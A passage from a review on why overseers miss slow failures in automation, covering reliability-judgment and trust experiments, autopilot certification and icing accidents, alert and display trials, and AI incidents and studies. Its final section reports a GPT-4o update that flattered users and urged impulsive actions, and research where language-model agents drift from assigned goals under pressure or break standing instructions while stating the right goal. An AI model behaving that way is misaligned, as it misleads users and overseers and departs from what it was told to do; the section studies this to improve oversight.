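Furuya and colleagues also concluded that students did worse than someone who simply counted successes. For example, a robot that had improved from 50 to 75 per cent would sort at least four of six objects correctly 83 per cent of the time, but students recognised this improvement only half the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because someone using this rule would often report an improvement that had not happened. A robot that had stayed at 50 per cent would also sort at least four of six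 objects correctly 34 per cent of the time.

These students responded too early, whereas the claim about slow failures might suggest they would respond too late. But they knew that a change was likely and had nothing else to do. The experiment mainly shows that people are poor at judging how many observations they need. Where declines are rare, the same weakness could lead a supervisor to raise false alarms after a run of bad luck, or to accept a short run of good results as proof that nothing is wrong.

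### Judgments that lag behind

Repeatedly asking people how reliable a system is can show how their opinion changes between the start of a decline and the moment they report it. Hutchinson, Strickland, Farrell and Loft did this in three experiments published in 2022 and 2023. Students classified ships on a simulated display with the help of automated advice. After each ship, they learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. The researchers changed the advice's reliability without warning.

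| Experiment | Reliability of the advice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% or 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, or about 75% throughout |
| 3 | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind and never fully caught up. The latest piece of advice also had a large effect on their estimates, so a single mistake could noticeably lower the next one.

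In a later analysis of 240 of these students, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared several models of how such estimates change. One of the simplest is the delta rule, in which a person's new estimate is

*new estimate* = *old estimate* + *α* × (*outcome* − *old estimate*),

where the outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. The version that fitted best overall had two such estimates running side by side, one slow and one fast. The person normally uses the slow one, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by enough to suggest that something has changed. Average learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 for the slow estimate and from 0.11 to 0.44 for the fast one.

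A slow learning rate is enough to produce a lag. With *α* at 0.03, a person whose estimate starts at 90 per cent takes about 23 ships to lower it to 80 per cent after reliability suddenly falls to 70 per cent. After 40 ships, the estimate is still about 76 per cent.

If reliability instead fell from 90 to 70 per cent over 1,000 ships, the same person's estimate would trail the truth by only about two-thirds of a percentage point. Their estimate would be more accurate throughout the decline than just after a sudden fall. But the decline would cause them very little surprise, and the fast and slow estimates would seldom differ except after a chance run of mistakes. This is another form of moving baseline. A person could judge the advice's current reliability quite well and still not realise that it had become worse, because that requires remembering how reliable it used to be. The experiments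 cannot test this prediction because every change in them was sudden.

The students varied widely in how they seemed to learn. In the group whose advice fell from 90 to 70 per cent reliability, a model with no learning fitted best for 47 per cent of those whose data clearly favoured one model. Strickland and colleagues point out that some of these students may not have been trying to follow the reliability of the advice. Even so, a 20-point fall that lasted for 40 ships had little effect on many students' judgments.

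Most students gave recent advice more weight than older advice, which helps when a system has really changed. If people weighted everything they had seen equally, a long record of success would make them very slow to recognise a decline. However, the students had at most 160 pieces of advice to learn from, and the researchers suspect that experienced operators may revise their opinions only after a notable event. Unlike many supervisors, the students also found out the right answer every time and had no other task.

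### Trust is a poor detector

Other researchers have lowered reliability in several steps and asked people how much they trust the automation. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares. An aid gave its recommendation first. Over 300 trials, its reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent for one group and rose from 50 to 100 per cent for another, changing by 10 points every 50 trials. Participants knew that the reliability might vary, but did not learn which answers were right.

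Trust started high and fell in the group with the declining aid, but it also fell in the group whose aid was improving from 50 per cent. Trust rose with an improving aid only in a further group, whose aid started at 70 per cent. Falling trust is therefore weak evidence that someone has noticed falling reliability.

A later study from the same laboratory, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), measured how people used an aid's advice as well as how much they said they trusted it. The 80 participants answered before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. The aid improved for one group and declined for the other. Stated trust did not change reliably in either group. The groups diverged in how often they switched to the aid's answer, with more switching as the aid improved and less as it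 declined, but the trend within each group was too weak to be conclusive.

Holland and colleagues take this to mean that people can change how they use an aid without changing how much they trust it. People would then be adapting to a decline that they could not report, like the students who kept reproducing a slowly turning pattern of dots. A simpler possible explanation is that a worse aid more often contradicts people who have already answered correctly, and they may be more confident in those answers than in their wrong ones. They could then switch to its answer less often without having changed their opinion of the aid.

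In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), another 80 people learned the correct answer after every trial, but their trust still did not follow the aid's reliability up or down. The feedback should have made a decline easier to notice, since for those who began with a perfect aid, a single mistake was enough to show that it was no longer perfect. Yet they trusted the aid more throughout than the others did, although by the end it was right only half the time, which is chance level. The statistical test for this difference seems to treat repeated ratings from one person as independent, so the difference is less certain than the published result suggests.

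None of these three studies included a group whose aid declined all at once, so they cannot show whether the steps made the decline harder to notice. A sudden decline can also do considerable damage. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people chose moves with AI advice. About 70 per cent of their final moves were good before the advice became worse, but only 21 per cent were good in the first five trials afterwards and 33 per cent in the next five. Most people did not recover quickly, whether or not they had noticed a problem. The moves they first chose without help were about as good as before, so the damage came from following bad advice.

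### Dishonesty that grows by degrees

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) compares gradual and sudden declines that end at the same level, although it studies declines in another person's honesty rather than in an automated system. In four experiments, people acting as watchdogs were more likely to accept cheating if it had developed slowly.

In the first experiment, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of how much money it held. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. The jar always held about 10 dollars. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed at about 10 dollars for ten rounds and then jumped to 14. For the other half, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round and reached 14 dollars in the eleventh. Both groups then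 saw the same estimates for the last six rounds.

Gino and Bazerman suggest that people judge each new action against recent ones, so a small step beyond something acceptable also seems acceptable. Here the moving baseline is a moral standard. They cite research on change blindness as a parallel.

Participants who approved a false estimate may still have noticed that it was false. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, and had a one-in-ten chance of a check that would cost them 5 dollars if the estimate was too far out. Approving a 14-dollar estimate therefore earned 56 cents and risked an average loss of 50 cents, so someone who knew the estimate was false could roughly break even by approving it. The conflict of interest was deliberate, because the experiment was meant to resemble the position of an auditor whose client pays the fees.

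The two groups also differed in what they had seen and possibly approved before the eleventh round. In the gradual condition, the estimates were more than 10 per cent too high by the fourth round, so by the eleventh, participants had seen seven inflated estimates and may have approved several. They could have been reluctant to go against their earlier decisions by rejecting the next one, even if they saw the problem. The paper argues that the effect came at least partly from a failure to notice the errors, but this first experiment cannot separate that from habit or self-interest.

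A more serious reason to set the findings aside is that Bazerman has since taken part in a direct replication of one of the paper's studies, and it did not confirm the original result. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website about the origins of the data in Gino's joint papers, Bazerman reported having lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer standing by them. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Harvard found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies, but this does not show that anything was wrong with the data in this one.

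Because the replication failed, this paper should not count as evidence that people judge gradual and sudden dishonesty differently, though the failure does not prove that they judge them alike. Later work on moral "slippery slopes" provides little evidence on this point, because much of it studies something else. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, for example, defines the effect as a wrongdoer's tendency to repeat and escalate their own misconduct, rather than an observer's failure to notice it.

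No experiment seems to have compared how well people notice gradual and sudden declines in the reliability of automation. None of the reliability experiments described here raised an aid's error rate to the same final level suddenly for some people and gradually for others. The case that gradual declines are harder to notice therefore rests on statistical theory and on experiments with other kinds of change, such as the slowly dissolving photographs.

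## Trials of alerts and displays that expose slow failures

Trials can help explain why people miss slow failures by giving them something they may have lacked and testing whether they notice sooner. For example, Vreuls and colleagues gave pilots a panel that named the failed axis, and its success suggests that the pilots had mainly lacked a clear cue. Trials of alarms are less informative because the alarm does the detecting itself. People who respond sooner with an alarm may previously have been looking elsewhere, or they may have been watching the right instrument but unable to tell a drift from ordinary fluctuation. Trials of displays that show a trend and leave the judgement to the person are more informative, but most of the trials described here used sudden failures.

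### What certification assumes

A manufacturer seeking approval for an airliner's autopilot must show that pilots can recover when it fails, which means making an assumption about when they will notice the failure. The FAA circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (AC 25.1329-1C, 2014) gives different assumptions for fast hardovers and gradual slowovers.

For a hardover, flight tests assume a delay before the pilot responds. Test pilots normally have to allow at least one second for recognition. They then wait another three seconds before starting to recover in climb, cruise or descent, or another second on an approach, when a crew should be watching closely. The total in cruise is about four seconds, close to the time Beringer and Harris's pilots took to respond to a runaway roll servo.

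The FAA assumes that pilots will recognise a slowover by the deviation it causes. On an instrument approach in changing wind, it considers it reasonable to expect pilots to recognise the failure once the pointer has moved one dot along the deviation scale. In smooth air, half a dot or less may be enough. In climb and descent, manufacturers can assume that pilots will notice a change in vertical speed, pitch, roll or heading. In cruise, they can assume that the altitude alert will reveal a slow climb or descent. However, the FAA warns that the crew may not recognise a slow roll in cruise for a long time unless the aircraft has a bank alert and the bank exceeds the alert's limit.

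These rules are based on the assumption that a pilot compares the instruments with a fixed reference and notices a failure at the same deviation however slowly it develops. This is a fair assumption for pilots who have a correct instrument and are checking it, such as those who caught Beringer and Harris's slow pitch drift. It is less realistic for a crew with no particular reason to look, as the FAA acknowledges in its exception for slow rolls.

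The FAA also does not allow a manufacturer in a hardover test to treat movement of the control wheel or column as enough for the pilot to recognise the failure. The captain of Flight 006 and most of the Delft pilots overlooked this cue.

### Ice that the autopilot hid

The FAA circular has a separate paragraph on icing because pilots may not notice ice gradually building up while the autopilot is flying. The crash of Comair Flight 3272 on 9 January 1997 is an example. The Embraer EMB-120 turboprop was approaching Detroit in cloud and light snow. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Embraer EMB-120RT*, controllers told the crew to slow to 190 knots, then 170, then 150, and finally to turn left at 4,000 feet.

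A thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the wings. The autopilot began the turn, and as the bank passed 23 degrees, it moved the control wheel to the right to counter the roll, but the bank kept steepening. With the bank past 45 degrees and the speed down to 146 knots, the stall warning activated and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rapidly rolled to 140 degrees and dived into a field, killing all 29 people on board.

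The pilots had not switched on the inflatable boots that break ice off the wings. The FAA's *Comair Findings* reproduces the NTSB's conclusion that the pilots probably perceived little or no ice building up. Comair's manual advised pilots who could not see the front of the wing to treat a loss of 10 to 15 knots as a good sign of ice. On this approach the crew had just slowed by 40 knots on the controllers' instructions, so a further loss caused by ice would have been hard to distinguish.

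Slow ice build-up contributed to the crash, but the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) identified the probable cause as failures by the FAA, including inadequate standards for flight in icing and a lack of minimum airspeeds. Comair had told its pilots in a 1995 memo not to fly below 160 knots in icing, but a later bulletin did not repeat this limit. The stall warning also did not account for ice, which makes a wing stall at a higher speed.

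Between 1989 and 1995, six other EMB-120s lost speed and rolled unexpectedly because of ice on the wings. Some crews had seen ice but thought there was too little to matter, and others had not realised they were in icing conditions.

AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) reports that after the Comair crash, the NTSB recommended that airline turboprop pilots disengage the autopilot and fly by hand whenever they activated the anti-ice systems, so that the autopilot could not hide the effects of ice. Crews are supposed to turn on ice protection before they enter icing conditions, so this rule would not depend on anyone seeing ice on the wing. The Delft experiment gives the recommendation modest support, since fewer pilots failed to notice the icing before the stall when they flew by hand. But flying by hand also takes attention, which a crew descending through cloud towards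 a busy airport may need for other tasks.

In 1998, the NTSB also recommended an audible warning whenever an aircraft's bank or pitch exceeded the limits that its autopilot would normally command. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), a proposal to rewrite the autopilot rules, lists this recommendation alongside an earlier one about failures too slow for the crew to feel. Slow failures were not the FAA's main concern. The review behind the proposal began after a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which the pilots and the autopilot worked against each other. The final rule, the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), came nine years after the Comair crash and covers only new designs and significant changes to existing ones.

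### Warning before the autopilot lets go

The circular's main remedy for masking, nicknamed "bark before bite", is an alert to the crew. The FAA had learned from accidents and incidents that an autopilot could work normally near its authority limit for a long time without the crew knowing, and that the aircraft could go out of control when the autopilot disengaged. The circular therefore advises manufacturers to consider an alert when the autopilot holds a sustained roll or pitch command, or when the bank or pitch exceeds the autopilot's normal limits. Uneven ice, fuel or thrust can cause a sustained roll command.

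The FAA prefers the autopilot to stay engaged in these conditions. If it has to disengage, the alert should come early enough for the pilots to put their hands on the controls and disconnect it themselves. This is a compromise between compensating for a fault and failing obviously, which is what Bainbridge wanted, because the autopilot alerts the pilots while it keeps correcting.

The flight data from China Airlines 006 give a rough idea of how much extra time such alerts could give pilots. The table shows estimates of when four possible alerts would have sounded, assuming that the control wheel moved steadily between the recorded points.

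| Alert set to sound when | Time | Before the captain disconnected the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| The wheel reaches half the autopilot's limit | About 10:12:44 | 126 seconds |
| The wheel reaches about 20 degrees | 10:13:10 | 100 seconds |
| The wheel reaches the limit | 10:13:43 | 67 seconds |
| The bank passes 23 degrees | 10:14:33 | 17 seconds |

An alert based on the autopilot's correction, set at half the limit, would have sounded more than a minute and a half before one based on bank. The bank alert, which resembles the NTSB's recommendation, detects the effect that the autopilot's correction was masking, so it cannot sound until that correction is no longer enough. The crew were already preoccupied, and nobody can know whether they would have responded to either alert.

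An alert based on the size of the correction also gives more warning of slower faults. If a steadily growing fault takes an hour to use half of the autopilot's authority, an alert at that point leaves the crew another hour to deal with it.

The FAA bases this advice on service experience rather than a controlled trial, and the circular gives no figure for how large a correction should trigger the alert or how long it should last. The circular also only suggests considering the alert and does not require it.

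### Displays of the automation's effort

Norman proposed a continuous display of the automation's effort, which would let the person judge the trend. Some EMB-120 pilots improvised one. AIN's *icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009) reports that Comair's pilots habitually rested a leg against the trim wheel to feel the autopilot raising the nose to make up for speed lost to ice. In one incident, the nose rose by seven degrees, which would have turned the wheel 1.3 times. The pilots lost control and regained it only after the aircraft had descended to 10,000 feet. The tail was substantially damaged. Embraer then recommended a placard telling crews to disengage the autopilot in icing, and the FAA made this mandatory.

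The Delft experiment, which used gradual failures, is the closest thing to a trial of an effort display. Touching the moving control column seemed to help pilots notice the icing but not the engine failure, so an effort display may help mainly when nothing else reveals the fault. A better test would randomly assign pilots to fly with or without a gauge showing how much of its authority the autopilot was using.

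How hard a system is working also matters to operators at sea. A dynamic positioning system holds a ship or floating platform in place by adjusting its thrusters against wind and current. Two experienced operators told researchers that they look for changes in key readings, and changes in thruster power can be an early sign that something is wrong. A vessel may hold its exact position while using far more power than before.

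### Flagging what changed while the operator looked away

Those interviews were part of an experiment at the Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of Twente, reported in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018). Twenty-two students monitored nine changing numbers, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the vessel's intended position. In half of the 12 scenarios, they spent the last two minutes or so on a different task. A loud alarm then told them to assess the situation and choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel. In some scenarios, an arrow appeared beside any number that had recently risen or fallen significantly, and it stayed there after the number had settled.

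| | Correct without arrows | Correct with arrows | Time without arrows | Time with arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched throughout | 80% | 70% | 14.6 seconds | Not reliably different |
| Looked away | 58% | 78% | 26.4 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

With the arrows, the interrupted students were about as accurate as those who had watched throughout, which is good evidence that they had lacked a record of what had changed. They were still much slower, and Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest this was because they also had to remember what they had been doing, which the arrows could not help with. The small gain in speed is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because it was significant only in a test that assumed in advance that the arrows would help.

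The arrows did not help students who had not looked away. Their accuracy was 10 percentage points lower with the arrows, though this difference could have been due to chance, and some complained that the arrows distracted them.

The scenarios included both sudden and gradual changes, but the researchers did not analyse them separately. Because the alarm signalled when to act, the experiment measured how well the students worked out what had happened, not how soon they would have noticed it by themselves.

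The arrows could be a poor aid for detecting slow failures. An arrow appeared only if a number had changed by more than a set amount within the past five seconds. The students learned to treat a change of 2 metres in the vessel's position as abnormal. If the arrow used the same threshold, a vessel drifting at 0.3 metres a second would never trigger it, because it would move only 1.5 metres in five seconds, even though it would move 36 metres in two minutes. The arrow would miss the drift for the same reason as a person who compares each reading only with the last few, because the baseline would move along with the vessel.

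Dynamic positioning systems have alarms set at a fixed distance, which would catch that drift. The display could also compare each number with its value when the operator looked away, so that the arrow could appear however slowly the number had changed. This would also suit operators who have been away for an hour, for whom a comparison over the last five seconds is of little use.

Even an improved arrow would miss some failures. In some scenarios a number froze to represent a faulty sensor or display. An aid that flags changes shows nothing in that case, so the operator has to notice that the usual small fluctuations have stopped.

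### Questions that keep people engaged

People might not need a better display if something made them check the one they have. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) tried asking questions of people who were supervising fully automated air traffic control. A yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen about every 100 seconds, and the person had 30 seconds to answer. Simpler questions were about the present situation, such as whether a particular aircraft was heavy. Harder ones required people to predict, for example, how soon a conflict between two aircraft would become critical.

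The eight participants were students and staff at Delft, not professional controllers. The automation failed after either 7 or 29 minutes, and they had to take over. Their workload then rose sharply, but it rose less after the harder questions, especially when the failure came at 29 minutes. They did not control the traffic measurably better after the harder questions, and no aircraft came too close together in any condition.

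This experiment did not directly test whether people notice slow failures, because the automation stopped all at once, an alarm announced it, and the participants knew it might happen. Every participant was also given questions throughout, so the experiment compared harder questions with easier ones and had no group without questions. Kim and colleagues concluded that the tool was probably too distracting for working controllers, though it might be useful in training.

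Questions could still help operators detect slow failures if answering them required a comparison with the past. Bainbridge observed that operators can write down readings without taking them in. A question such as "Is the correction larger than it was an hour ago?" is harder to answer mechanically because the answer can be wrong. Operators might still guess, as Kim and colleagues' participants did on some of the harder questions when they found them unclear. But the question would direct attention to the comparison needed to detect a slow drift. An experimenter could test this approach by asking half of the operators about trends and the other half about present values.

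### Showing drivers what the car has detected

The 2026 driving study *From Awareness to Intent* tested whether drivers notice a failure sooner when they can see how the automation interprets the road. In a moving simulator, 48 drivers supervised a car that failed six times to respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no warning. One group had no added display, a second saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path, and a fourth saw both.

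When the automation failed, the box around the hazard was missing, or the planned path ran straight into it. A missing box is a passive failure, like the missing highlights in Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment, but a driver can see a planned path that runs through a pedestrian.

Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events analysed, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they succeeded. Those who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than those with no display or with both. The researchers suspect that showing everything at once gave drivers too much to take in. In a statistical model, all three displays appeared to help indirectly by making drivers more aware, which made a successful takeover more likely.

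The evidence for that indirect benefit is weak. The drivers rated their awareness after each event, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian, for example, may well report having been aware of the situation. With only 12 drivers in each group, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

The displays had a clearer effect on trust. The planned-path display raised trust ratings by about 16 points and the combined display by about 21, compared with an average rating of 46. Higher trust without a clear improvement in takeovers is not necessarily good, because people who trust a system more may check it less.

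All six failures involved a missed hazard that drivers had roughly ten seconds to deal with. The study included no steering fault that grew slowly. Displaying the car's planned path could in principle help drivers notice such a fault, because they could compare the path with the lane markings. But if the car had misjudged its own position, it might draw the path in the middle of the lane while steering towards the edge, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s electronic map showed the ship on its route when it had drifted off it.

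### False alarms, thresholds and reliance

An alert for slow failures has to distinguish a rare fault from a lot of normal variation. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault large enough to threaten control develops once every 50,000 flight hours, and that its alert gives a false alarm once every 500. Pilots would then hear about 100 false alerts for every real one. They would have good reason to doubt the alert and might stop responding, much as nobody responded to Flight 401's chime. The FAA repeatedly advises manufacturers to choose thresholds that crews will not consider a nuisance.

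A designer can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold or by requiring the correction to last longer. Waiting ten seconds to rule out a gust would have made little difference to the crew of Flight 006, since an alert at half the limit would have come two minutes before the captain disconnected the autopilot. Raising the threshold can hide a fault that stops growing before it reaches that level. For example, a fuel imbalance might grow until the autopilot was using 45 per cent of its authority and then stop. An alert set at half the limit would never sound, and the aircraft would fly normally, but the autopilot would have only about half of its usual authority left to correct for an engine failure that pulled the aircraft in the same direction.

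Alerts can also make people check less for themselves, as the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm and Bowden and colleagues' highlights seem to have done. Certification can also rely on alerts. The FAA lets manufacturers count on a deviation alert when they estimate how soon pilots will recognise a slow failure on an approach. This is reasonable while the alert works, but the estimate doesn't apply when a pilot has to notice the failure without it.

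Trials of new aids seldom examine this risk. In Van der Kleij and colleagues' experiment, the arrows worked throughout, and the students used them for less than an hour. Researchers could run a longer trial in which the arrows fail without warning after several weeks of use, then compare the operators with others who had never used arrows.

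## Slow drift in AI systems and the people who oversee them

An AI system that answers questions or writes software can get slightly worse, or just different, without ever giving a clearly wrong answer. Its overseers include the developers who release it, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it every day, and each sees only part of what it does.

### Where the change comes from

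People can start giving an unchanged system different work. In October 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, investigated complaints that its programming agent, Codex, was getting worse. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor.) Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that users were connecting the agent to more outside tools and that a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell as compactions accumulated within a session. Someone whose sessions grew longer over several months could therefore get worse results from the same model.

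Developers also change models in small steps. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in about a year, and such updates often combine many minor adjustments. Developers can also change only a model's settings, such as how long it reasons before answering, or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message.

An agent can stray from its goal during a single task even if nobody changes anything. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal, often through actions that each seem reasonable. For example, an agent that checks other agents' work may insist on answers that are beyond doubt, so the team may never finish.

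Finally, the overseers' standards can change. A reviewer who approves AI-written code every day might gradually accept less testing. Standards can also rise, so a model that impressed someone in its first week may disappoint them two months later. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that GPT-5 no longer felt like the model released at launch, but admitted having no technical evidence. Either the model or the user's expectations might have changed, and the user had no record that could show which.

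### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was an abrupt change, but it shows how bad behaviour can pass a developer's tests when none of them measures it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

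The problem took about three days to recognise after the release. Before it, a few of the expert testers who try out each new OpenAI model by hand had thought this one felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those results over the testers' impressions. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery, but no test before the release measured it.

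OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause the problem. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward probably made the flattery worse.

If the same change had taken six months, user ratings might have made it look like steady improvement. Anyone relying on those ratings would have been in much the same position as Beringer and Harris's pilots when their attitude indicator drifted, because what they would normally check was itself misleading.

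### Faults that affected some answers

In August 2025, a fault in Anthropic's AI model Claude lasted much longer than it otherwise would have because it affected few answers at first. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces that summer's complaints about Claude to three overlapping faults in the systems that run it. On 5 August, those systems began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers greatly increased the misrouting, which peaked on 31 August at 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

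Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it opened an investigation in early September. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the misrouting began but six days after complaints rose sharply.

A rough calculation shows why the first 24 days were so quiet. Suppose 10 per cent of answers are poor anyway and every misrouted answer is poor. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, an ideal observer would have to check about 16,000 answers before the evidence favoured a decline by 100 to 1. With 16 per cent misrouted, about 54 would be enough.

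The misrouting also affected users unevenly. Once a request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one misrouted message, while on Amazon's cloud service the fault never affected more than 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. One user could have seen a sudden decline while a colleague saw none, and the conflicting reports made it harder for Anthropic to find a cause.

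Anthropic's regular tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In December 2024, engineers had also added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped words, and the workaround hid a deeper fault. They exposed that fault on 26 August when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the bug's cause.

In March 2026, Claude Code users again began reporting that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, identifies three changes to the product. On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug caused the program to clear reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with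 less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its answers short, which made it worse at programming.

| Change | Began | Complaints | Developer recognised the problem | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | Within days | 27 April | Rollback began 28 April |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Sharp rise on 29 August | Early September | 4 September, with some servers later |
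| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | Gradually, from user feedback | 7 April |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not dated | After more than a week of investigation | 10 April |
| Claude Code's shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | Not dated | By 20 April | 20 April |

These dates do not show that slower changes take longer to notice, because all five changes were abrupt inside the system and they differed in how many people they affected and how obvious the symptoms were. The reduced reasoning lasted 34 days, but Anthropic had announced it in the program and spent part of that period trying to make the setting clearer. Some of that time was closer to knowingly tolerating a mild fault than to failing to detect one.

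Together, however, the 2026 changes could easily be mistaken for one gradual decline. They affected different users at different times, and Anthropic wrote that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". The company began investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning had suppressed the lost-reasoning bug in most command-line sessions, so testers missed it even when they used the same version as customers.

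The same bug also forced the system to reprocess more text with each request, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their usage allowances unusually quickly. Those users reported this as a separate problem. As with the turned control wheel on China Airlines Flight 006, a sign of the fault was visible, but people did not connect the two.

User complaints can also suggest a larger fault than the one that exists. When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its headline measures had shown no immediate evidence of a decline, and a dedicated team working full-time for a week found no single large cause. The team did find slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Tibo attributed the complaints to a mixture of small faults and changes in behaviour over time.

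Like accident reports, these accounts are a biased sample, because they cover only declines that users complained about and the developer chose to explain.

### Agents that stray during a task

Researchers can measure drift more directly when they set the agent's goal themselves. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, each agent received emails and news articles that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but no order to switch.

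The main score measures how far the share of its budget that an agent puts into the right stocks falls under this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2, and the highest possible score is 1. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful prompt, which told them to ignore emissions completely, removed most of the drift.

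The agents had more trouble in another test, where they had to pursue profit for a while, then switch to reducing emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The models more often failed to sell old stocks than to buy the right new ones. Without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks, but it kept more of the wrong ones the longer it had pursued profit. A supervisor who approved each trade would have seen little wrong, because the problem was the sales the agent did not make. Pilots studied by Vreuls and colleagues had similar trouble noticing an autopilot that had stopped responding.

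Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were partly copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced those actions with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the record alone does not explain it. Their direct evidence for copying was only suggestive. If they are right, an agent's baseline for its next decision shifts with its past actions.

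*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports this idea. The researchers put newer models under the same kind of pressure for 30 quarters, and almost none drifted. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading experiments. In one version, most models correctly identified the goal and spent new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. Asking such an agent about its goal could therefore give false reassurance, although in Arike and colleagues' experiment the models' stated goals had broadly matched their conduct.

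Programming agents can also stop following an instruction they obeyed at first. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 programming tasks in a row, along with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. The comments in the code contained arguments against the instruction. In one experiment, the instruction was to save time by relying on an earlier security check instead of repeating it. GPT-5 mini followed this instruction at the start of all ten runs but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. The researchers concluded that organisations cannot rely on checking compliance only at the beginning.

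The average across runs rose gradually, but each agent may still have changed abruptly. On any one task, the agent either followed the instruction or broke it, and if ten agents each switch suddenly at a different point, their average will rise gradually. Menon and colleagues saw something close to this when they reversed an agent's goal partway through a run, since the agents almost always pursued one goal or the other rather than mixing them. Someone supervising a single agent may therefore face an abrupt, silent failure even when the published graph shows a slow decline.

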